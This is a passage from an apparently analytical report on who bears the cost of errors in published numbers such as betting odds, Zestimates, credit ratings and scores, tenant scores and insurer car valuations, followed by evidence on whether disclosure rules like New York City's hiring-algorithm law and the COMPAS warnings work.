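There is less evidence on newer models. AmWager, an online betting company, tested its own algorithm, TRU Odds, on more than 100,000 races. *AmWager TRU Odds Analysis* (McClure, 2024) reports that the average gap between TRU Odds and the final odds was nearly 60% smaller than the gap for morning lines. Some of the improvement probably comes from having later information, because AmWager designed TRU Odds to inform bettors in the period leading up to the start, while the track sets its morning line well in advance.

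### Machine-learning lines at Santa Anita and other tracks

Horse Racing Nation now uses a machine-learning model to make the official morning lines for Santa Anita, Laurel Park, Colonial Downs and Louisiana Downs, and says it has produced lines this way for three years. Until recently, people made the lines at Santa Anita. In 2024, TrueNicks' *Siegel Named Santa Anita's Morning-Line Oddsmaker* reported that the track had chosen racing analyst Jeff Siegel to replace the retiring Jon White.

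The company also publishes "projected odds", which use the same kind of forecasting but change as horses drop out and new information arrives. Its founder, Mark Midland, told a conference that they use hundreds of data points and that the company updates them every 10 minutes, according to the National HBPA, an association of racehorse owners and trainers. The newer information alone should make projected odds more accurate than a printed line, so a good result for them wouldn't show that the morning line had improved.

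Before Horse Racing Nation began making morning lines, it measured the accuracy of existing ones. Among the big circuits, it found the largest errors in Southern California, where Santa Anita is. Repeating the analysis on its own lines there would show whether its model is more accurate than the people it replaced. Its announcement of its projected odds gives no accuracy figure, and the company does not appear to have published such a comparison elsewhere.

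Bettors learn who made the line only if someone chooses to tell them. A Kentucky Downs press release (2021) named the betting-technology company BetMakers as the maker of its line. The Standardbred Owners Association of New York announced Yonkers Raceway's change to a computer-made line about a month after it happened, in *A new morning line at Yonkers Raceway* (2014), which said regular bettors might have noticed a subtle difference.

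The missing notice probably did little harm at Yonkers, since TrackMaster's lines had tested better than most tracks' own. As with home values, publishing an error figure would help more than naming the maker, because errors vary widely between tracks.

### What betting regulators control

Governments license bookmakers, but they regulate the bets themselves more than the odds. US states with legal sports betting generally require bookmakers to submit written house rules to the regulator. These rules explain how the bookmaker settles each kind of bet, what happens if a match is abandoned, and when the bookmaker may cancel a bet. Regulators also decide which events and types of bet to allow. Massachusetts, for example, forbids bets on its own colleges' teams except in tournaments.

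Some states also regulate which data bookmakers use to settle bets. In Illinois, a sports league can require bookmakers to use its official data for bets on anything other than the final result, unless the league can't supply the data on commercially reasonable terms. The rule protects customers from bets such as "most rebounds" being settled with faulty data, but it doesn't address errors in the model that set the odds.

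Customers can usually take a dispute with a bookmaker to an outside body. British bookmakers must offer free access to an independent dispute service if they can't resolve a complaint. In Australia, many online bookmakers hold their licenses in the Northern Territory, where a public commission rules on betting disputes. A customer can use these procedures to argue that the bookmaker settled a bet wrongly or canceled it unfairly, but a complaint that the odds were poor value would fail because the customer accepted them.

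None of these rules requires a bookmaker to disclose how it sets its odds or whether a model sets them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't either, because a price is a prediction rather than synthetic content. Britain requires online casino games to display the player's chance of winning or the average share of stakes that the game pays back. A slot machine's designers know those figures exactly, while a bookmaker can only estimate the chance that a team will win. It does have that estimate, though, because it needs one to set the price.

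### Canceling bets for an obvious error

Most house rules let a bookmaker cancel a bet, or settle it at the correct price, if the odds were an obvious error. The usual justification is that a customer who sees a price of 500–1 on a team that is winning easily knows it is a mistake. Without such a rule, one misplaced decimal point could put a small bookmaker out of business.

In September 2018, FanDuel's system in New Jersey briefly offered 750–1 on the Denver Broncos when they were about to take the lead late in a football game. A customer bet $110 and was due $82,610. At the intended price of 1–6, the profit would have been about $18. FanDuel at first refused to pay, citing an obvious pricing error, but paid in full after a few days of bad publicity, and the case never produced a ruling.

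Courts have been stricter about errors that customers couldn't see. In January 2018, Andrew Green won about £1.7 million on a blackjack game run by the British bookmaker Betfred. The company refused to pay because a software defect had made the game more generous than intended, citing terms that excluded liability for malfunctions. In *Green v Petfre* (2021), the High Court in London ruled for Green without a full trial. It held that the terms did not cover what had happened, that Betfred had not drawn them sufficiently to Green's attention, and that they were unfair under consumer law.

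The judgment concerned a casino game, so it doesn't settle what would happen to a mispriced sports bet. A short, prominent clause limited to errors that a reasonable customer would notice would have a better chance in court than Betfred's terms did. But it would cover fewer model errors, because a model's price is more likely to be wrong by a fifth, which no customer could be expected to notice, than by a factor of 4,000.

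Errors in parlays are even harder to classify. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission refused a request DraftKings made in late 2025 to cancel parlays that had won about $934,000. DraftKings' software had let a customer combine several bets on how many hits one Toronto Blue Jays player would get in the same playoff series.

For example, suppose the player has a 50% chance of at least five hits and a 35% chance of at least six. Anyone who gets six has also got five, so the chance of both is 35%, and the fair payout is $2.86 per $1. Software that wrongly treats the events as unrelated multiplies the chances, gets 17.5%, and would pay $5.71. The customer may well have known the odds were wrong, but the bookmaker wrote the software, accepted the bet, and would have kept the stakes if the player had stopped at four hits.

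The best argument for strict limits on cancellations is that a bookmaker that can review a price after the customer wins, but never reopens one after the customer loses, keeps the gains from its errors and passes the losses to customers. Requiring the regulator's approval before a cancellation, as Massachusetts did in this case and Nevada does in general, reduces the temptation to cancel only winning bets. It would be fairer still to require bookmakers to refund losing bets affected by the same error.

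### US bills on AI in betting

The American bills on AI in betting mostly address addiction and contain little about the accuracy of odds. GamblingHarm.org's *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tracks them. The best known is the federal SAFE Bet Act, introduced in 2024 by Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would ban sportsbooks from using AI to track individual bettors, make personalized offers, or create betting products. The current version was pending in late 2025 and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

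State bills have covered similar ground:

- Illinois's SB 2398 and Oklahoma's HB 1537 would have banned much the same things as the federal bill. Both stalled in 2025.
- Another Illinois bill, HB 1565, would have stopped betting apps from collecting data in order to predict how a customer will gamble.
- New York's S5537 would ban push notifications and text messages from betting apps, and A8916 would ban the use of AI for tracking and advertising. Both were pending in late 2025.

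An executive order of December 2025 that aims to block state AI laws could also discourage legislators.

The ban on AI-created products is the part that could affect odds, but its reach is unclear. The Illinois bill's version includes microbets, bets on small events during a game, such as the next pitch. If "creating" a bet means inventing a new type of wager, a bookmaker could still use a model to price ordinary ones. If it includes generating the price, the ban would cover most of what Kambi now supplies, since the company says AI generates the offers. Bookmakers would then have to go back to human traders or older formulas and would probably offer far fewer bets. Some supporters would welcome that, but a ban on AI pricing would treat an accurate price on the final score the same as a stream of microbets, which does more harm.

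### Whether a label on odds would help

Like other labels without an error figure, a notice that said "odds set by AI" wouldn't show how accurate the odds are, and it wouldn't show the bookmaker's margin either. The usual argument for leaving odds unlabeled, that results expose bad prices quickly, holds for the bookmaker but only partly for everyone else.

When a bookmaker's odds imply a 50% chance after its margin is removed, a tester needs about 2,500 independent matches to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true chance is 50% or 52%. The World Cup had 104 matches, and over that many, an error of nearly 10 percentage points could be due to chance. Kambi's 100 million bets on the tournament don't make up for the small number of matches, because huge numbers of those bets depended on the same few matches. A company that prices every soccer league can collect enough matches within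 months. Outsiders can do the same for the main bets by using archives of past odds. Researchers have generally found those odds close to calibrated, except that longshots win less often than their prices imply.

Parlays within a match are harder to test. To tell a 0.2% chance from 0.15%, a tester would need about 32,000 independent bets, and few people outside the betting company have a record of the prices. Skilled customers can't be relied on to correct the errors either, because the system that sets the odds can also limit how much each bet may win.

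A label would be more useful if it stated the average share of stakes that the bookmaker keeps on that type of bet. Customers who saw "about 5%" on a single bet and "about 17%" on a four-part parlay could compare them without knowing anything about the model. Bookmakers could produce this figure easily, and regulators could check it. New Jersey and Illinois already publish how much bookmakers keep on parlays and on other bets. To check the models themselves, regulators could require bookmakers to file their prices and results for each type of bet, which they already record to pay winners.

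## Who pays when a published number is wrong

A bookmaker that posts a wrong price pays for the mistake unless it can cancel the bets. Most other publishers of reference numbers lose nothing directly when a number is wrong. The loss falls on the people the number describes, or on those who relied on it, unless a court or regulator shifts it. Whether they do so usually depends more on which law covers the number than on the size of the error.

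### Zestimates as opinions

Vipul Patel listed a home for $1.495 million while Zillow showed a Zestimate of $1,333,350, about 11% lower. Patel contended that the figure scared away buyers, according to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. He and other owners asked Zillow to raise or remove the estimates for their homes, and sued when it refused.

The owners argued that Zillow was appraising homes without a license and deceiving buyers. In its brief, Zillow (2017) replied that the Zestimate was constitutionally protected opinion, and that ordering its removal would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech in advance. The appeals court ruled for Zillow in 2019 under state law, so the owners got nothing and the estimates stayed up. Illinois makes unlicensed appraisal a crime and lets an agency impose fines, but private owners can't sue under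 that law, according to Justia's summary of *Patel v. Zillow, Inc* (2019). The state's law on deceptive trade practices covers statements of fact, and the court held that Zestimates are opinions.

The opinion defense is reasonable for the estimates themselves. A Zestimate predicts a price that nobody knows yet, and Zillow warned users that it could be wrong. Zillow reported at the time that its median error was below 6% and that its estimates missed the sale price by more than 20% in about 15% of sales. But those error rates are statements of fact, so a company that misreported them would have a much weaker defense. The suits against First Street rely on this distinction, challenging what the company said about its scores as well as the scores.

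A second owner lost in New Jersey the same month, in a case called EJ MGT v. Zillow. The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *Another Failed Legal Challenge to Zillow's Zestimate* that the fraud and disparagement claims failed partly because Zestimates are opinions. A claim that Zillow had interfered with a sale failed partly because the owner didn't identify any buyer who had been put off. That problem would remain even if courts treated Zestimates as facts, because owners usually can't identify buyers who skipped a listing.

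Goldman treats Zestimates as entertainment, "much like going to an astrologer". That is hard to square with the evidence that Zestimates influence list prices.

### Credit ratings as free speech

De Bruyne explains in *Liability of credit rating agencies* that rating agencies have long argued that their grades are only predictive opinions. In the United States, they also argue that the First Amendment protects those opinions. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the software company Compuware, whose debt Moody's had downgraded, because Compuware had no evidence that Moody's knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Few plaintiffs can meet that standard, which courts developed for libel suits against newspapers.

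The defense is weaker for ratings that the public never sees. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to note ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. The case later settled.

An Australian court went much further. Between November 2006 and June 2007, 13 local councils in New South Wales bought constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), the same kind of product Moody's misrated because of a coding error. The bank ABN Amro created the notes, S&P rated them AAA, and Local Government Financial Services, the councils' adviser, sold them. The notes soon fell to less than 10% of their purchase value, according to Greenacre and O'Connor's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*. Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) put the councils' losses at about A$30 million.

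In November 2012 the trial judge, Jayne Jagot, found S&P liable to the councils, even though they had no contract with S&P and its documents warned readers not to rely on its ratings when investing. Jagot accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that publishing one also implies that the agency reached it on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. That implied statement was false. For example, S&P had used the bank's figure for how much the underlying market would fluctuate, which was far too low, instead of working out its own.

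Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding in 2014, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). The bank and the adviser were liable too. The judges said council officers "could never have asked the right questions" about such products, Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reports.

Even after this ruling, investors who can assess a product themselves, or pay someone to do it, would find it much harder to show that a rating agency owed them a duty of care, according to CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*. As of 2014, this was the only case in a common-law country (one whose law rests largely on court decisions) in which investors had won a judgment against a rating agency over the crisis, according to UNSW's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed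 by Federal Court on Appeal*.

US authorities got a larger sum by settling. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had inflated ratings of mortgage securities to win business while promising investors objectivity. S&P argued that such promises were "puffery", sales talk that nobody takes literally, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It signed a statement of facts but admitted no violation of law. S&P also paid $125 million to settle a separate suit by CalPERS, California's public pension fund.

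The Australian and US cases succeeded where Patel failed by challenging how the company had reached its number. This requires evidence from inside the company, which the Justice Department could demand and the councils obtained through a long trial. A homeowner would struggle to afford a similar investigation or trial.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Americans have stronger rights over credit scores because the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) protects people who have no contract with the credit bureau. A bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports, and people can sue if it doesn't.

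On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some calculations that depended on dates then used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was in the past, an old late payment would have looked more recent than it was. The scoring models, including FICO's, worked as designed, but Equifax gave them wrong inputs until April 8.

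Equifax said in August 2022 that scores had shifted by at least 25 points for about 300,000 people, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* (2022). The CFPB order reports only decreases, of at least 10 points for more than 600,000 people and at least 25 points for 139,000. Both accounts could be right if roughly half of the shifts of at least 25 points were increases.

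| Who acted | When | Amount | People affected | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | March 2024 | $485,000 | About 51,000 in the state | The state |
| New York | January 2025 | $725,000 | About 76,000 in the state | Penalties, and restitution for some people |
| CFPB | January 2025 | $15 million | Those above, and people whose disputes Equifax mishandled | A civil penalty |
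| Class action | Preliminary approval in August 2026 | $100 million | About 4 million nationwide | People who file claims, after lawyers' fees and costs |

The Pennsylvania figures come from the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) and the state's settlement, and the New York figures come from Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) and Newsday. Each state collected less than $10 per affected resident. The CFPB's penalty was larger, but it mostly concerned how Equifax handled disputes, and the order included no compensation, according to WTOP's *Equifax Ordered to Pay $15 Million* (2025).

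The class action is the only one of these that offers money to most of the people affected. Equifax denies breaking the law, but under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) it would pay $100 million and get none of it back, however few people claim. Lawyers for the class called the settlement the largest ever in an FCRA class action, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

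Split among 4 million people, $100 million is $25 each. If fees and costs took $36 million and one person in ten filed a claim, each claimant would get $160. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for willful violations, without proof of loss, so a win at trial could have been worth at least $400 million. But the class would have had to prove that Equifax acted willfully. For carelessness, each person has to prove an actual loss.

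The settlement also compensates people unevenly. It covers anyone whose reported score "differed" from the correct one, including people whose scores were too high. A claimant's share apparently depends on how many others claim, not on how far the score moved. Someone who lost a mortgage over a 30-point drop could receive the same as someone who got a cheaper loan by mistake. The person who lost the mortgage can opt out and sue individually, but anyone who neither claims nor opts out gets nothing and gives up the right to sue. The final hearing is on January 22, 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), almost five years after the error.

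Some people may have recovered money sooner, because Equifax notified lenders, who compensated customers at Equifax's expense, according to WHEC's *New York AG settles with Equifax over credit score errors*. This is probably the best remedy for an overcharged borrower, because the lender knows what rate it would have offered with the correct score. It does less for someone who was refused a loan and then bought nothing.

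### SafeRent's tenant scores

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas led a class action in Massachusetts arguing that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, which are public rent subsidies. Vouchers pay on average more than 73% of the monthly rent directly to the landlord, but the score gave no credit for them, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the applicants. Landlords could not adjust the score.

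SafeRent argued, as suppliers of scores usually do, that its customers made the decisions. The applicants' lawyers, supported by the US Justice Department, replied that the algorithm still played a role in who got housing, and the judge refused to dismiss those claims, as Fortune (2024) reported. The German credit bureau SCHUFA had already made the same argument and lost.

The court approved a $2.275 million settlement on November 20, 2024, in which SafeRent admitted no fault. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation in certain reports, including those on applicants who use vouchers. Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently receive a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

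If SafeRent develops a new score for these applicants, an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. Jurimatic's case summary, *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*, names the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, as the approver. This is stricter than the rules for US lenders, who choose their own testers. A civil rights group has good reason to look for unequal results but may be less interested in whether the score predicts unpaid rent, and a full validation would need to check both.

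The settlement paid only applicants in Massachusetts, and it does not cover wrong scores for people who do not use vouchers. The legal theory behind it applies only to discrimination, so it would not cover a score that was equally inaccurate for everyone.

### Software values for totaled cars

When a crash destroys a car, the insurer generally owes the owner the car's "actual cash value", roughly what a buyer would have paid just before the crash. Insurers often calculate this with software that finds similar cars for sale and adjusts their prices by formula, much as the simplest home-valuation models do. The owner has a clear legal right to this payment under the insurance contract, but it is disputed whether owners can enforce that right together.

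The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026). In 2019 Jessica Clippinger wrecked a 2017 Dodge minivan in Tennessee. State Farm's software found four similar vans advertised at $15,800 to $18,803. It cut each price by about 5%, or $790 to $940, on the assumption that buyers negotiate. It then adjusted the prices for mileage and features and averaged them, and State Farm paid the result, $14,490.

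Clippinger sued, arguing that online price comparison has largely ended haggling over used cars. State Farm then invoked a policy clause that sends disputes to appraisers. Its appraiser valued the van at $14,432, Clippinger's at $17,757, and a third, court-appointed appraiser at $18,476. Two of the three agreed on the highest figure, and State Farm paid more than $4,000 extra.

The 5% cut explains less than a quarter of that gap. The remainder came from other judgments about the van's value, although Clippinger had accepted the rest of State Farm's method as sound. This helps Clippinger by suggesting that the software can be wrong by much more than the suit alleged, but it also helps State Farm by suggesting that nobody can find a particular car's value by adding the 5% back.

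On April 24, 2026, the court ruled 10–7 that about 90,000 Tennessee customers could not sue as a class. The majority reasoned that State Farm had promised to pay each car's value, not to use a particular formula. A customer might have received the full value despite a bad adjustment, so a jury would have to value every car. The dissenting judges replied that State Farm's software had already weighed each car's mileage, options and condition, and that the class disputed only one step. They pointed to an Arkansas trial in June 2025, where a jury found for a class on the same adjustment and calculated damages by removing it.

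Five other federal appeals courts had already blocked similar class actions, four of them in 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Nixes Class Actions Against Progressive Over Actual Cash Value* (2025), one of those rulings undid class actions against Progressive in Pennsylvania over its "projected sold adjustment", which does much the same thing. *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey* (Simpson, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to approve a class against GEICO in September 2026.

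Owners have done better elsewhere:

- In Colorado, Progressive agreed to pay $15.24 million to settle a class action, according to Aljets (2026), in *Progressive agrees to settle Colorado total loss class action lawsuit*.
- In Seattle, State Farm was found liable in two class actions and was disputing the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses*.
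- In Ohio, a state appeals court allowed a class against Progressive in July 2025, as Sellers, in *Class action challenges Progressive over total-loss vehicle pricing*, describes. The case went to the state supreme court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Davenport v. Progressive Direct Insurance Co* (2026) lists it as pending.

The majority in Clippinger's case has the better reading of the contract, but under its ruling small errors cost the insurer almost nothing. Suppose the adjustment lowers an owner's payout by $800. To dispute it through appraisal, the owner might pay $400 for their own appraiser and $200 for half of the third appraiser's fee. If they won, they would gain $200 for weeks of effort. Most people would sensibly accept the insurer's offer. Across 90,000 owners, an unjustified cut of that size would total $72 million.

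### Disclaimers, indemnities and bought-in models

Companies that use a number generally answer for it to their own customers, even when they bought it from a supplier. Clippinger sued State Farm, not Audatex, which supplied the software. In 2023, US bank regulators told banks that using an outside supplier doesn't reduce their own duty to follow the law. Likewise, lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, and appraisers are still responsible for their conclusions, when they rely on a supplier's number.

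The contract between the vendor and the user then determines who bears the cost. Vendors commonly sell data and models "as is", disclaim any promise of accuracy, and cap what they will pay at the fees they have received. A user with enough bargaining power can demand an indemnity, a promise to cover the user's losses.

Suppose a lender pays a vendor $100,000 a year for scores. A coding error makes the lender overcharge 1,000 borrowers by $600 each, and it refunds the $600,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the lender recovers $100,000 and loses $500,000. With a full indemnity, it recovers everything. Whichever company bears more of the loss has more reason to test the scores. Small lenders often have contracts with a cap but lack the staff to test the scores.

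Neither arrangement pays borrowers unless the lender owes them something. If a lender refuses an applicant in good faith because of a wrong score and gives accurate reasons, it has probably broken no rule. The applicant's only claim is then against the bureau that produced the score.

### People with no one to sue

Negligence law gives more protection to people who rely on a number than to people the number describes. In most US states, someone whose only loss is financial can sue a careless supplier of information if they belonged to the limited group the supplier meant to guide and lost money by relying on the information. The Australian councils were in a similar position. Patel was not, because Patel never believed the Zestimate, although buyers may have relied on it.

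A homeowner with a wrong property score has the same difficulty. The owner has no contract with the company, did not rely on the score, and may never learn which buyers relied on it. The FCRA solves this problem for credit scores by giving rights to the person scored, but no general US law does the same for home values or climate-risk scores. The owner can complain or hope that an attorney general sues, but might get no money even if the state wins.

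Buyers who relied on a free public number don't have a much stronger case. They can't easily claim to belong to a limited group when anyone can see the figure, and the website has usually told them not to rely on it. Renters denied an apartment because of an inaccurate score may have a claim under the FCRA or discrimination law, but they can pursue it only if they find out that the score was the reason.

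### Whether strict liability would stop useful estimates

The simplest way to close these gaps would be strict liability, which would make publishers pay for harmful errors even if they had been careful. The main objection is that publishers would stop publishing, which seems plausible for home values. About 17% of Zillow's off-market estimates miss by more than 20%. If half of those are too low and 4 million homes sell in a year, about 340,000 sellers would have a claim. At the rate Malik and Manzoor found, an estimate that is $80,000 too low takes about $12,000 off the expected sale price. Claims would total about $4 billion a year, compared with Zillow's 2024 revenue of about $2.2 billion. This is an upper-end figure, because estimates usually improve once a home is listed, but even a quarter of it would probably end the free Zestimate. Buyers and sellers would then lose the benefits that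 researchers found in Pittsburgh.

Rating agencies reacted this way to a milder rule. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to liability as experts if they consented to having their ratings quoted in a prospectus, the document that offers securities to investors. They could have defended themselves by showing that they had investigated with reasonable care, but they refused consent instead. New public sales of some asset-backed securities stalled because SEC rules required the prospectus to include the ratings. The SEC quickly let issuers leave them out, and later extended that permission indefinitely. The agencies kept publishing ratings elsewhere, so the episode shows only that they would avoid one legal risk.

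The objection is much weaker against liability for carelessness. Credit bureaus have worked under the FCRA's standard of reasonable procedures for decades and still sell scores. Since 2013, EU law has let investors and rated companies claim damages from a credit rating agency that breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and agencies still publish ratings there. A rule for home values and property scores could be narrower, making a publisher pay only if it left a number up after receiving proof that a fact behind it was wrong, such as the address. The publisher could avoid liability by correcting the fact or withdrawing the estimate for that house.

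## Evidence on whether disclosure works

People who sue over a wrong number usually wait years for a result, and many get nothing. Lawmakers hope that disclosure will help sooner, by warning people about a number before they rely on it. For the warning to work, companies have to comply, readers have to notice and understand the disclosure, and at least some of them have to act on it. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Even if every company publishes a notice, for example, readers may ignore it. Disclosure may also lead publishers to improve a number, because outsiders can see its errors.

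Researchers have tested few of the disclosure rules for credit scores, home values and similar numbers, so some of the best evidence comes from other fields.

| Question | Closest evidence | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies comply? | New York City's law on hiring algorithms | A similar case: scores that employers use to screen job applicants |
| Do readers notice and understand? | Warnings on court risk ratings | A similar case, and nobody has tested the warnings directly |
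| Do people act differently? | Experiments with FICO scores and flood scores, and studies of credit-report disputes | The numbers themselves, but the experiments showed people the number, not its error |
| Does the number improve? | US hurricane forecasts | A similar case: a public agency that publishes its own errors |

### Whether companies comply

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools based on older statistical models as well as machine learning.

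The auditor compares how the tool treats people of each sex and race. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't forbid any result. The audit also doesn't have to test whether people with high scores do the job better.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

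These figures don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between interviews and experience, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and interviews and experience 35% each, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights. Some employers may also have sent their notices by email, and others may not have used such a tool at all.

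An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers withheld bad results. Employers have a strong incentive to withhold them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

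In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

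The 17 potential violations are more worrying than they first appear because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The problems included the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. Neither review covered companies that had published nothing.

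The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is a weak defense, because an employer that publishes nothing leaves little evidence, and a department that relies on complaints will rarely hear about such employers. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found.

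Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. No count since these changes appears to show whether more employers publish audits.

Some rules for reference numbers have the same weakness as New York's. Surveyors, for example, also decide for themselves whether they have to disclose AI use, so a client who is told nothing can't tell whether the firm broke the rule. The SEC, by contrast, can see which rating agencies haven't published default statistics, because it knows which agencies are registered.

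### Warnings to judges

Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule and still tell the reader little. Some US courts attach written warnings to the scores they use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The judges who read these warnings have more training and time than most home buyers.

The leading case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses an older kind of statistical model, rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending in a report prepared for his sentencing. The judge mentioned the ratings and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the sentence was unfair because the company kept its method secret, so defendants could not challenge its scientific validity.

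The court upheld the sentence but required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to include written cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs each factor.
- The scores describe groups of people with similar records and can't identify a particular person as high-risk.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
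- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.
- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges also may not use the scores to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and they must explain what other factors support the sentence.

The cautions are accurate, but a judge would struggle to use them. They are the same for every defendant and give no guidance on how much less weight to give a score. A sentence such as "of the people in this state with this score, 40 in 100 were convicted again within two years" would be more useful, but nobody could have written it for Wisconsin because the tool had not been tested there. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the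 case. If the state's highest court found the tool hard to understand after full legal argument, a trial judge with a page of cautions is unlikely to do better.

Two other states went further in 2019, although their laws cover scores that courts use before trial instead of at sentencing. Idaho lets the public inspect the data and records that developers use to build and validate these tools. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and developers can't claim trade secrecy to stop them. An earlier version of the bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias, but legislators replaced that requirement with these disclosure rules. California requires agencies that use such tools to validate them at least every three years, and to publish the validation studies and the weight of each factor.

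These laws give defense lawyers and researchers much more information than Wisconsin's cautions do. But no study appears to have tested whether either law has improved scores or decisions, or whether Wisconsin's cautions have changed any sentences.

### What judges do with a score

Trials of the scores themselves suggest how much a warning could achieve, because a warning can't change much if the score barely influences a judge.

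The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Its court uses the Public Safety Assessment, an older kind of formula that adds up weighted points for age and eight facts mainly about a person's criminal history. The formula scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it has a separate flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these results into a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Court commissioners see the recommendation at a person's first hearing and may ignore it.

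*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner the scores only if the number was even, so defendants in the two groups were similar on average. In the first 1,891 cases, commissioners released people without cash bail in 705 of the 948 cases with scores (74%) and 705 of the 943 without them (75%).

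Some changes did not show up in the overall figures. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, analyzed the full trial and found that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% went free without cash bail when the commissioner saw their scores, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not.

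Providing the scores had no measurable effect on later outcomes. In the group with scores, 28% of people had a new criminal case before their first one ended, compared with 27% in the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. In Dane County, people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail also seems to have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect score could have helped with only those defendants. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make commissioners' bail decisions more accurate, and that following the formula alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to the commissioners.

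The formula's factors and weights are public, but it took a comparison with what defendants did to show that the score worked poorly in the county. The county learned this because it had agreed to an experiment before fully adopting the tool, which almost no lender or insurer does.

Results may differ elsewhere. In Utah, for example, judges make the first decision from paper files without a live hearing, so a score could carry more weight. The same research group ran a trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial for a different analysis.

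### Showing borrowers their credit scores

People are more likely to act on a number about themselves. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The lender, Sallie Mae, let borrowers see their FICO score, which comes from an older statistical model, on its website. Some borrowers received quarterly emails telling them the score was available, and a control group did not.

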